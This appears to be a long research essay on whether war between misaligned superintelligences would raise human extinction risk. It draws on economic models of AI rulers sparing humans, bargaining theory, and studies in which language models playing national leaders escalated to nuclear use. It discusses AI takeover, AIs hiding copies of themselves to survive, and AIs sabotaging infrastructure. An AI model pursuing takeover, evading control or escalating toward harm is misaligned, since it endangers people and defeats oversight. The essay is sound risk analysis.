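The lowest value of b matches Greenblatt's estimate for Redwood Research of the chance of extinction after an AI takeover. That estimate includes some deaths from races between AIs, so the figure without conflict would be somewhat lower. The highest value represents the view of Soares and Yudkowsky, who gave no number in the passages above. At that value, even a war that was certain to happen and to kill any survivors would add only 5 percentage points to the chance of extinction.

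If Soares is right to doubt long wars, the extra risk would be even smaller. If the chance of a serious conflict were 5 percent instead of 30, and b were 95 percent, the possibility of war would add about an eighth of a percentage point.

Much of the gap between 25 and 95 percent comes from different guesses about whether AIs would have any reason to spare people. Greenblatt agrees with Soares that everyone would die if AIs held all the power and had no such reason. Both views therefore put b close to 1 for two AIs that are indifferent in this strict sense. War adds much more to the risk if the AIs have a weak reason to keep humans alive.

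The biosphere needs its own value of b, which is probably higher because shelters would save only people. War could then add more to the risk of human extinction than to the risk of losing the biosphere, even if the fighting did more damage to other species than to people.

The formula also leaves out the chance that a conflict saves humans who would otherwise have died, perhaps because one AI protects them to use them against the other. If that chance is s, the change in risk is c × (q × (1 − b) − s × b). With q at 50 percent and b at 95 percent, conflict would reduce the risk of extinction if s were above about 2.6 percent. With the same q and b at 25 percent, it would increase the risk whatever the value of s.

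## The view that rivalry between AIs would protect humans

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive for what they produce. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson argues that this motive would often be enough to prevent catastrophe. He also expects people to do better under several rival superintelligences than under one, because workers who could leave for a rival's territory would be harder to exploit.

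### Thompson's model

Thompson imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips and gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc, which humans own, and it can buy or steal it. He works through four cases, each worse for humans than the one before.

At first, humans can punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI gains most if it steals and goes unpunished, gains less if it trades, and loses if it steals and is punished. Humans will punish a theft only if doing so harms them less than tolerating it. In that case, the AI expects to be punished for stealing, so it trades.

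In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other areas. The game now repeats without end. In each period the AI can trade, steal everything or skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. If it ever steals everything, people permanently move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete by taking less.

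Let S be what the AI gains in one period by stealing everything, T what it gains by skimming, and s what it gains in each later period once people have left. Let δ be its discount factor, the same measure of patience as Saklakov's γ. Skimming forever is worth T / (1 − δ), and stealing everything is worth S + δs / (1 − δ). The AI therefore skims if:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose stealing everything yields 100 tonnes of zinc at once and 10 tonnes in each later period, while skimming yields 40 tonnes every period. The condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the AI skims if its discount factor is at least two-thirds.

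| Discount factor | Value of skimming forever (tonnes) | Value of stealing everything (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 |
| two-thirds | 120 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 1,090 |

In the third case people have nowhere to go, because one AI dominates or the AIs collude. The same inequality applies, with a tax in place of skimming. People who lose everything have little reason to mine more zinc, so a patient ruler leaves them enough to keep them working. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He accepts that its rule might amount to slavery, but argues that it would give its slaves food, medical care and education if that let it extract more from them.

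In the last case the AI has only one chance to take from humans. Thompson suggests this could happen if many AIs each had a weak claim to the same people's zinc. He borrows the humans' defence from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People mine only enough for themselves, which leaves almost nothing to steal. The AI can then ignore them, or pay in advance for zinc they will mine later. If ignoring them is worth I, trading is worth E and β is the discount factor for the wait, the AI pays when β ≥ I / E, which is 0.6 if I is 30 and E is 50.

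Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor flee, and the AI is short-sighted. He warns that training AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could therefore backfire.

But none of the four cases involves fighting. In the second, the rivals have secure borders because none is strong enough to rob another, which is closer to a settlement than to a war. A war could take away both the chance to flee and the AI's reason to be patient.

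### The argument from nature and history

Kiel Brennan-Marquez, in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, also expects restraint, but argues mainly from biology. He thinks powerful agents with different goals usually end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other.

Gelada monkeys, for example, let Ethiopian wolves wander near their young, which the wolves could easily eat. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily among the monkeys. Divers swim away from jellyfish instead of exterminating them, and people hardly think about plankton. Brennan-Marquez adds that rival companies and criminal gangs often look for new markets because destroying each other would be more expensive.

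A superintelligence could exterminate humans far more easily than humans could exterminate jellyfish. Brennan-Marquez argues that this greater ability alone doesn't make catastrophe more likely, because a superintelligence could also avoid humans or cooperate with them more easily. People don't trade with ants largely because the two can't communicate, but an AI could talk to people.

This argument gives too much weight to the species that have survived alongside humans and leaves out those that humans have already wiped out. Jellyfish and plankton are also unusual in living where people build very little. Brennan-Marquez concedes that human indifference has been much worse for rainforest plants and animals. People would be in the same position if AIs wanted the land under human cities and farms.

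None of his examples involves two powerful rivals fighting across a weaker species' home. Human wars are a closer comparison, and their effects on wildlife vary. During Mozambique's civil war, soldiers and hunters killed more than 90 percent of the large animals in Gorongosa National Park to eat or sell. The strip between North and South Korea has become a refuge for rare cranes because neither side could use the land, which both armies have kept almost empty since 1953. Two expanding AIs would probably use most of the land they held, leaving few such refuges.

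### What human work would be worth

Thompson's argument relies on comparative advantage, so it works only if a superintelligence wants something that humans make. For example, an AI that was better than people at mining zinc might still leave the mining to them and save its computing power for designing nanomachines.

Restrepo (2025) argues in *We Won't be Missed* that once AI can do every job, nobody needs to pay a person more for that work than the price of the computing that would replace them. Wages stay above zero because computing is scarce, but labour's share of total income falls towards zero as the supply of computing grows.

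Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how long this might take. He cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, and about 10^21 for all the world's computers. On the lower estimate, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the computers' capacity. If computing capacity doubled every 30 days, like industry in the earlier example, it would match the brains after about 16 months, or about 23 months on the higher estimate. In either case, ten months later human brains would provide only about a thousandth of the total.

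The real period could be much shorter, because an AI doesn't need to reproduce a whole brain to do most jobs. The need for human workers would therefore protect people best at the start, when the AIs might still depend on industry that humans run. It might protect hardly anyone in a war that began two years later.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* is more hopeful. It argues that people and AIs are imperfect substitutes and can both gain by specialising, though its author agrees with a reader that people guaranteed work might still not earn enough to eat. In the model in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026), by contrast, the most powerful agents never benefit weaker ones economically in equilibrium. If that is right, the advance payments in Thompson's last case would not happen.

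Even useful workers might not be worth the resources they need. The economist Mancur Olson noted in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that hunter-gatherer bands had little reason to keep slaves, because captives produced too little beyond their own food to justify guarding them. Modern workers produce far more, but a superintelligence might produce even more with the same land and energy, as Yudkowsky argued about sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*.

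We can add this to Thompson's inequality. Let L be what the AI gains in each later period by using the people's land and energy itself. After stealing everything it receives s + L per period, so it spares people only if:

δ(S − s − L) ≥ S − T

In the zinc example, if L is 30 tonnes or more, the cleared land gives the AI at least as much in every later period as the tax would, so the AI will take everything however patient it is. If L is above 30 tonnes, a more patient AI gains even more by clearing the land, because it cares more about later periods.

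Competition for human producers and competition for land therefore have opposite effects. If two AIs compete for producers, each has a reason to treat people better than its rival does, but if they compete for land, energy and matter, each has a reason to take these first. People who flee leave their land behind, so an AI that wants the land may benefit when they leave.

In Thompson's model, a patient AI would also limit pollution because sick or hungry people produce less for it to tax. But with two AIs, each would lose only part of the output that its pollution destroyed. Suppose each taxes half of humanity at a rate of one-third. Each then receives a sixth of all human output, so it gains from pollution that spreads everywhere unless the total damage is more than six times its own benefit. In a war, it might even welcome damage to the rival's half.

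Other species get even less protection, because the AI would preserve only what its workers needed. Zinc miners, for example, need clean water and crops, but they could keep working if whales went extinct.

### Whether people could flee

In Thompson's second case, people flee only because the rival would take less from them. Thompson suggests the rival might want less zinc, be kinder or be better at stealing. If two AIs at war both needed as much zinc as possible, people might gain nothing by moving from one to the other.

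*The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) points out that kings and warlords usually fought over territory instead of attracting subjects with lower taxes. Serfs could not legally leave the land, and free peasants had few other places to go. A lord could promise to take less, but nobody could make him keep the promise.

In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, adding rival lords leaves peasants worse off. Each lord uses part of the peasants' output to pay warriors, who fight other lords over the rest. Total output can fall below what the peasants would produce with no state. The peasants survive in this model because the lords need them, but a superintelligence might not need humans.

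A ruler whose people are leaving can also stop them. About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. In a war between AIs, workers who changed sides would strengthen the enemy, so an AI might imprison them or kill them deliberately, rather than as a side effect of the war.

Studies of civil wars differ on how rivalry affects civilians. Using monthly data on African conflicts from 1989 to 2010, Wood and Kathman found in *Competing for the Crown* that existing rebel groups attacked civilians more when new rivals appeared and when rebel groups fought each other. *Network competition and civilian targeting* (Dorff et al., 2023) links violence against civilians to the struggle for resources in wars with many armed groups.

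*Violent Competition and Terrorist Restraint* uses data on 290 organisations in civil wars between 1970 and 2018 to argue that groups that fight each other have a reason to avoid brutal attacks. They use up their own resources and depend more on support from civilians, whom brutal attacks would turn against them. An AI that made its own weapons and electricity would not need that support.

### How war shortens an AI's horizon

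Thompson's third case comes from Olson, who wanted to explain why people in 1920s China preferred the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed them heavily, to the roving bandits he fought. Olson argued that a roving bandit takes everything and leaves, while a stationary bandit like Feng takes from the same people every year, so he leaves them enough to live on and protects them from other thieves.

This restraint lasts only while he expects to stay. Olson argued that a ruler with one year left gains by seizing anything worth more than the tax it would bring in that year. A ruler with no future behaves like a roving bandit.

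The economist Tyler Cowen doubted that real rulers were so rational, pointing out in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) that Stalin and Mao were stationary bandits but did not act like profit-maximising businessmen. A superintelligence might pursue its goals more consistently than either, but it would spare people only if keeping them productive served those goals.

Evidence from eastern Congo also suggests that stationary bandits behave as Olson predicted. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) examines how armed groups there responded when demand rose for coltan, a bulky mineral that miners cannot hide. The groups settled at the mines, taxed the output and protected the miners. Villagers were better off when a militia or the army settled among them.

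*On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) examined what happened when such a group lost its territory. The FDLR, an armed group from Rwanda, controlled most villages in one Congolese chiefdom and earned about six times as much there from a yearly household tax as from pillage. In 2009, a force of 30,000 Congolese and UN soldiers drove it into a nearby forest. The FDLR could no longer tax the villages, so it increased its pillaging there by 350 percent.

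The increase started from a low level, since the FDLR had carried out violent thefts in only about 6 percent of its villages each year. But after the attack, the same fighters switched from taxing these villages to plundering them, while their pillaging elsewhere did not change. One former fighter told the researchers that those who pillage "know they cannot stay".

A similar calculation applies to the zinc example. Suppose each period lasts a year and the AI's discount factor is 0.99, but a rival might capture the territory. The AI must multiply 0.99 by its chance of still holding the territory next year. Once the chance of losing it exceeds about 33 percent a year, or 3.2 percent a month, the result falls below two-thirds and the AI takes everything. People near the front would therefore be in more danger than people deep inside secure territory.

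Fast growth can have the same effect even if the border is secure. If industry doubles every 30 days, a tonne of zinc that the AI puts to work today is worth two tonnes next month. Even a perfectly patient AI then has an effective discount factor of 0.5 per 30-day period, so it takes everything. In the example, it would choose a tax instead only if its industry grew by less than 50 percent per period.

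Paying in advance also becomes riskier. If ignoring people is worth 30 to the AI and trade is worth 50, as before, the AI will not pay when a rival has more than a 40 percent chance of seizing the zinc before delivery. Thompson expects the AI to ignore people then, which would leave them poor but alive. But if the AI wanted their land, it would have no reason to leave them there.

Patience might also make war more likely. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, modelled rivals for whom winning today brings a lasting advantage. They found that war became more likely as the future became more important, because the winner could enjoy that advantage for longer. The patience that gives an AI a reason to preserve its workers could therefore lead it to start a war in which those workers die.

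## Whether superintelligences would fight, and for how long

Two AIs that fight both lose factories and computers that they could have kept by making a deal. Superintelligences might not always find such a deal, even though they would be better than people at working out what they would lose in a war.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) argue in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* that capability alone doesn't guarantee that AIs will avoid conflict. They discuss AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do), but their reasoning also covers more capable systems. In one part of that work, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton lists two causes from Fearon, private information and the inability to commit credibly to a deal, and adds incompatible commitments and goals for which war is not a loss.

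### Why they might fight

Suppose A doesn't know whether B has a hidden stock of weapons. B's chance of winning a war is 50 percent with the weapons and 30 percent without them. As in Fearon's example, the prize is $100 and war costs each side $20, so B would settle for $30 if it has the weapons and $10 if it doesn't.

If A offers $30, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A keeps $70. If A offers $10, it keeps $90 when B is weak, but when B is strong it gets a war worth only $30. The low offer is the better gamble if A thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be weak. If A is 75 percent sure that B is weak, it will therefore offer $10, and war will follow a quarter of the time if that estimate is sound. B could prevent the war by showing A its weapons, but A might then learn how to destroy them.

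Suppose the AIs are equally strong and both know it, but B is about to open factories that will double its industry. Under the fourth-power rule used earlier, A's chance of winning would drop from 50 percent to about 6 percent. A can expect $30 if it attacks today. Once the factories open, A would expect to lose money by fighting, so B could keep the whole prize. B would promise A $40 for peace, but it would have no reason to pay later, so A attacks. B can't pay in advance because most of what two growing AIs would divide doesn't exist yet.

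The same problem arises when the AIs can't divide what they both want. If each wants to be the only superintelligence on Earth, they could toss a coin instead of fighting, but the loser would have no reason to shut itself down.

AIs that can make binding promises might still end up at war. Suppose each can alter itself so that it will attack unless it gets at least $60 of the $100 at stake. If only A does this, B does better by accepting $40 than by fighting for an expected $30. If both do it before either learns what the other has done, they demand $120 between them and must fight. Committing can still be a rational gamble. If the AIs would split the money evenly without commitments, A gains on average by committing whenever it thinks B is less than 50 percent likely to do the same. Fearon leaves this cause out because he assumes that rational leaders will settle on a peaceful outcome when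 one is available.

An AI can also be indifferent to humans and spiteful towards its rival. Suppose each AI counts every dollar the other loses as a gain of 50 cents for itself. Both then prefer a split to war only if each gets between about $43 and $57, instead of between $30 and $70. If each counts the other's loss as a full dollar, no split is better than war for both. Clifton considers such extreme spite unlikely, but says milder spite makes every other cause of war more dangerous because it leaves fewer acceptable deals. Training could produce spite by accident. If developers select AIs for how well they do relative to their opponents, an AI can succeed by harming the others, even if it also ends up somewhat worse off.

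### How they might avoid a war

When B has hidden weapons, it needs to prove its strength without revealing where they are. Human governments find this very hard, but two AIs could each put a copy of themselves on the same sealed computer. The copies would inspect each other and send out only what the originals needed for a deal. A would learn that B has an even chance of winning, but not why, and would raise its offer to $30.

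B could also disclose its secret on condition that A first commits to an agreement, which in Clifton's version is a lottery. A commits not to use the secret of B's weapons against B, and to accept the result of a lottery that gives B the same chance of winning as a war would. B then reveals both the secret and that chance. If the chance is 50 percent, each AI expects $50 from the lottery instead of $30 from a war, because neither pays for any fighting. Clifton argues that AIs able to make such conditional deals always have an efficient outcome available, so if they still hide information from each other, they must be unable to disclose it reliably.

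If AIs can prove their strength without exposing a weakness, the strongest will do so even without an agreement, to make others back down. Everyone then knows that a silent AI isn't among the strongest, so the next strongest gain nothing by staying silent. This continues until only the weakest have a reason to stay silent.

A value handshake could solve the problem of broken promises. The two AIs build a joint successor whose goals are a weighted mix of theirs, check its design together, and hand over their factories and weapons to it. If one wants paperclips and the other wants staples, the successor makes both. One AI would no longer need to attack before the other's new factories opened, because the successor would own them. The handover would be risky, since one AI could keep its weapons after the other had given up its own. The AIs might reduce that risk by disarming in many small steps.

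Clifton suggests backup rules for when the AIs' demands clash. An AI could demand $60 but commit to a second bargaining procedure if its rival's demand is incompatible, and to a third if the second fails. This works only if both AIs adopt such rules and the rules are compatible.

### Why these methods might fail

An AI that is hard to inspect might have to build a more transparent successor before it could make any of these deals, and it could fall behind its rival in the meantime. If the work delayed its growth by ten days and industry doubled every 30 days, the AI's share of the prize under the fourth-power rule would fall from 50 percent to about 28 percent. Both AIs might prefer to become transparent together, but neither could safely go first.

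AIs might also become able to start a devastating war long before they could inspect a rival's workings or design a complete successor. Clifton thinks AIs at that stage might be little better than humans at solving these problems. This limitation matters less for two mature superintelligences, but their predecessors could start the war, or make binding commitments that the superintelligences inherit.

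Some obstacles might remain no matter how capable the AIs became. B could submit an altered copy of itself for inspection, or hide a data centre that the copy knew nothing about. Even a perfect copy would not prove how many missiles B had buried in a mountain. Clifton adds that in the far future, the willingness of AI civilisations to fight might depend on so many details that a rival could learn it only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power.

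Better ways to make binding promises don't prevent clashing demands either, because each AI still has to choose its commitments without knowing all of its rival's. They might even make war more likely, because an AI that can make believable threats has more reason to issue them, and it will have to carry out the ones that fail. According to Clifton, unpublished models from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, support this concern.

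War is therefore probably most likely early on, when growth is fastest relative to what each AI owns and the AIs have had little time to develop ways to trust each other. Clifton does not estimate the probability that they would fight.

### What determines the length of a war

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model in which each side destroys enemy forces at a rate proportional to its own size. Let A and B be the two sides' initial forces, with A the larger, and let k be the number of enemy units that each unit destroys per day. The weaker side has nothing left after:

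t = (1 / 2k) × ln((A + B) / (A − B))

The table uses a k of 0.1, so two equal forces would each begin by losing 10 percent a day.

| Size of A's forces compared with B's | Days until B has none left | Share of A's forces that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 99.5% |
| 2 times | 5.5 | 87% |
| 1.1 times | 15 | 42% |
| 1.01 times | 27 | 14% |
| Equal | No end | Falls towards zero |

The rate is only illustrative, and at a tenth of that rate every war would last ten times as long. Replacing losses doesn't change a war's length if both sides' forces grow at the same percentage rate. With the 93-day lead discussed earlier, one AI would have about 8.6 times as much industry as its rival, and the war would last just over a day.

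A surprise attack could shorten a war between equals. If A destroys 30 percent of B's forces before B can respond, B has no forces left about nine days later. This gives each AI a reason to strike first, which is another commitment problem.

In this model, even closely matched AIs finish fighting within a month, but the model assumes that each side can find the other's forces. An AI is software, so it could survive the loss of its army and factories. Suppose the winner has a 10 percent chance each month of finding any given hidden copy. Finding a single copy would take ten months on average, and finding the last of a thousand would take about six years. If the copies could double their number every month, the winner would have to find more than half of them each month to reduce their number. The war would continue during this hunt, though there might be little heavy fighting because a copy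 without factories would be weak.

The cause of the war also affects how long it lasts. If A attacked because it mistakenly thought B was weak, it would learn its mistake by fighting. Suppose A began 90 percent sure that B was weak, and expected to win 70 percent of battles against a weak B and half of them against a strong one. After three defeats in a row, its confidence would fall to about 66 percent, just low enough to make accepting the $30 offer the better choice. The war could then end quickly, unless B had been hiding its reserves to make A overconfident.

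A commitment problem doesn't go away in the same way. If A attacked to stop B's factories from opening, it would have the same reason to attack the day after a ceasefire. Even if A had destroyed the factories, B could rebuild them. The two AIs might fight until one was disarmed, or until they could build a successor that both trusted. The war could still be quick if A's first strike disarmed B.

A war over clashing commitments would last as long as the commitments required, which might mean a week of punishment or fighting until one side is defeated. Some AIs might keep fighting even after winning. Clifton describes an unforgiving agent that would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept anything less than its preferred deal.

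Long, heavy fighting therefore requires two closely matched AIs and a reason for war that still holds after the first battles. Soares's doubts about drawn-out wars concern the first condition.

### What language models do in crisis games

Researchers can't yet test how superintelligences would behave, but they have made language models act as national leaders in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

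The best-known newer study is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

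At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 95 percent of the games, and the level of threats against major cities in 76 percent. The first figure includes every option above limited use, some of which are only threats, so it may slightly overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and the simulation's random accidents pushed it to the top level. No model chose any of the eight concessions.

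Games with no fixed deadline lasted 21.6 turns on average, of a possible 40. Of all 21 games, 18 or 19 ended in a knockout (Payne gives both figures). Length depended heavily on which models played. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4 and finished on turn 7, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In both games each side judged the other highly credible, so believable threats did not reliably keep the peace, though this evidence comes from only one game per model.

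GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. A player that expects no further rounds has less reason to fear retaliation, much like Olson's ruler with one year left.

Payne's game also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Payne told the players in one scenario that appearing weak would make their allies defect, and in another that whoever struck first would probably survive.

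League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, where they let AI players describe their own moves. The players represented two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. They avoided war, even in a version where one country had received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and can't say whether the stated objective or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

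A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), also found less escalation. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions based on 151 scenarios. In the scenarios about escalation, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 percent of the time, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 percent of its answers. These were single decisions, so no crisis could build up over several turns. Models asked the same question five times gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases.

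The language of a question can change a model's answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a scenario in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Newer models can also be inconsistent. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test, asked whether to save 1,000 civilians with a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, but did so 27 times when they were Iranian. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

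Such simulated wars also end differently from one study to another. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations with AI models in which decisive victories were rare and most crises ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining under severe damage. Payne's games always produced a winner, but the scoring made that almost certain.

These results are weak evidence about superintelligences. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that published writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and shows of resolve but has much less about accepting defeat. A model trained on it may be repeating what strategists wrote. League and Dawson saw something similar in a set of Napoleonic wargames, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Matlin (2026), in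 *Position*, lists a failure of strategic imagination as one of five ways wargames with language models go wrong. A superintelligence would presumably be better at finding strategies that nobody had written down.

The models in Payne's games also had nothing of their own at stake, and they could not use any of the methods that Clifton thinks might prevent a war. They could announce their intentions but could not prove them, and they had no way to sign a binding treaty or merge into a joint successor. If the games apply to real conflicts between AIs at all, they probably apply to early ones, in which the AIs have powerful weapons but no reliable way to trust each other. A better test of Clifton's argument would compare how often the models fought with and without the ability to inspect each other's instructions and sign agreements that the simulation enforced.

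## What they would attack, and how loss of infrastructure kills people

An AI runs on computers, so a rival could defeat it by corrupting its software, taking over its computers or cutting off their electricity. People nearby might never notice corrupted software, but losing electricity could soon leave them short of water, medicine and food.

### From quiet sabotage to war in space

The least physical way to fight is for one AI to secretly sabotage the other's software. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the whole war could happen almost unnoticed. Killing all humans would require machines on every continent, while destroying an AI might require only one well-planned strike on its software, data centres, power sources and backups. Researchers would find that an advanced system had stopped working and might never learn why.

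This is speculation, and such a war would stay quiet only if the attacker found every hidden copy of its rival before any of them could hit back. Soares and A. Nobody both expect an AI to exterminate humans because humans might build another rival. If so, nearly all the deaths would be deliberate.

Sabotage can also spread beyond its target. In 2017, Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with malicious software called NotPetya, which spread around the world and disrupted the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. A superintelligence could probably control its software weapons better, but one indifferent to humans would limit their spread only if it harmed its own interests.

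An AI might prefer to seize its rival's computers, which would weaken the rival and strengthen the attacker. The electricity would stay on, but people would lose whatever those computers did for them, such as processing payments or storing hospital records. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin imagines a computer virus that spreads from one country's banks through many connected AI systems. Tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services, and the economy collapses.

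Humans have already physically attacked data centres in war. Iran and the United States attacked at least five in the Gulf region in 2026, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Iran said it hit an Amazon site in Bahrain because Amazon provides cloud computing for US military intelligence, but such a site can also serve ordinary businesses. An insurer told CNN that owners can do little to protect these sites from drones and bombs. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates were still offline months after the attacks.

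When one data centre fails, its customers can usually switch to another. An AI could protect itself in the same way by keeping copies in many places, so destroying a few buildings would not defeat it. Its rival would have to hit many data centres at once, or attack what they share, such as power stations and communication cables. It might also attack chip plants, but mainly in a long war, because existing computers keep working without them.

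*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar escalation, in which states begin by covertly sabotaging each other's AI projects, move on to cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres and their power plants, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. The paper also proposes building data centres away from cities. That would leave fewer people close to the explosions, but a distant city that used the same power plant would still lose electricity if the plant were destroyed.

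An AI that wanted to capture mines, factories and power stations intact would need robots to occupy them. Fighting over these sites would endanger people nearby, as it does when human armies fight over a town. Martin expects cyberattacks to become a serious danger first, then autonomous drones and automated command, and orbital weapons last. Martin was writing about wars that humans direct, but the same order suggests that AIs in an early war would rely mostly on software and on weapons humans had already built.

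In space, the AIs might attack satellites, solar collectors or orbiting factories. Few people would die in the attacks themselves, but losing navigation satellites could disrupt the phone networks and power grids that use their time signals, and debris could make some orbits unusable for years. Two AIs that had moved most of their industry off Earth could fight a very large war without destroying what people need, as long as neither attacked the other's remaining bases on the ground.

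### What AIs and people both need

An AI doesn't eat, but it needs most of the other things that keep a modern city alive.

| Resource | What an AI needs it for | What people need it for |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Running computers, robots and factories | Pumping water, running hospitals, heating homes, keeping food cold |
| Fresh water | Cooling data centres and power stations, making chips | Drinking, sanitation, growing crops |
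| Transport and fuel | Moving ores, parts and robots | Moving food and medicine, running tractors and ambulances |
| Factories and mines | Making chips, robots and power equipment | Making fertiliser, medicines and spare parts |
| Communications | Coordinating its copies and machines | Calling for help, making payments, running the grid |
| Crops and clean air | Nothing, unless it needs human workers | Staying alive |

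Sometimes one plant provides several of these. Kuwait gets about 90 percent of its drinking water by removing salt from seawater. In July 2026, Iranian strikes damaged a Kuwaiti plant that produces both electricity and fresh water (Hammerschlag, 2026, *Iranian strike damages a Kuwait desalination plant*). By the following Monday, Iran had hit Kuwaiti power and water plants four days in a row, according to Naharnet's *Kuwait says Iran hit several power, water plants on Monday* (2026). An AI that attacked such a plant to stop its rival's computers would also cut off people's water, even if it gained nothing from the loss of water.

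The AIs might not always share infrastructure with people. Some data centres already have their own power stations, and an AI preparing for war would want more that do. If its computers didn't use the public grid, a rival would gain little by attacking that grid. A rival that expected to win might also want to capture the grid undamaged. But if the AI's computers used the same grid as homes and hospitals, a rival indifferent to people would attack the grid whenever that was even slightly easier than attacking the computers.

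Attacks on infrastructure would therefore be most dangerous to people early on, before the AIs had built separate systems. That is also when war between them seems most likely. In a later war, AIs that seized land and energy to grow might endanger people more than attacks on infrastructure would.

### How a blackout kills

Some people die within hours of losing power because they depend on electric ventilators or oxygen machines. Others run generators indoors and die of carbon monoxide poisoning. In New York City, an outage can also stop lifts and the water pumps in buildings with more than six floors, as *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* describes.

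If the power stays off for days, hospitals run short of generator fuel, patients miss dialysis and water treatment fails. Over the following weeks, pharmacies run out of medicines, and petrol stations can't pump fuel for the lorries that bring food. Eventually farmers have no fertiliser for the next crop.

Researchers measure the death toll of a blackout by comparing the number of deaths with the number normally expected. On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours, and officials reported eight deaths. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated that 167 more people than expected died in Spain between April 28 and 30, with a plausible range of 28 to 300.

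They found no clear increase in deaths in Portugal. Over the full week, the estimate for Spain fell to 72 excess deaths, with a range that included zero. One explanation is that the blackout killed very frail people who would otherwise have died a few days later. An earlier paper, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days, also with a range that included zero.

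During the blackout of August 2003, about 90 more people died in New York City than expected, an increase of 28 percent, according to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*. Researchers suggested that the causes included the strain of climbing stairs, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies.

Hurricanes cause longer blackouts, but they also kill people through wind and flooding. To separate these effects, *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* compared residents of Florida nursing homes that went through Hurricane Irma in 2017 with and without power. Deaths among residents of homes that lost power were about 25 percent higher within seven days and 10 percent higher within 30 days.

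Puerto Rico had a far longer blackout that year, after Hurricane Maria destroyed its grid. After a month, only nine of the island's 68 hospitals had their power back, and engineers needed more than 200 days to restore it to most residents, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*.

Officials at first reported 64 deaths from Hurricane Maria. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, counted 1,650 more deaths in the six months after the storm than in the same months a year earlier. The population had shrunk by about 3 percent between the two periods, so fewer people would have died at the earlier death rate, and the excess was about 2,200 deaths. Other estimates they cite range from 2,975 to 3,500. Deaths from heart disease, diabetes, Alzheimer's and sepsis rose.

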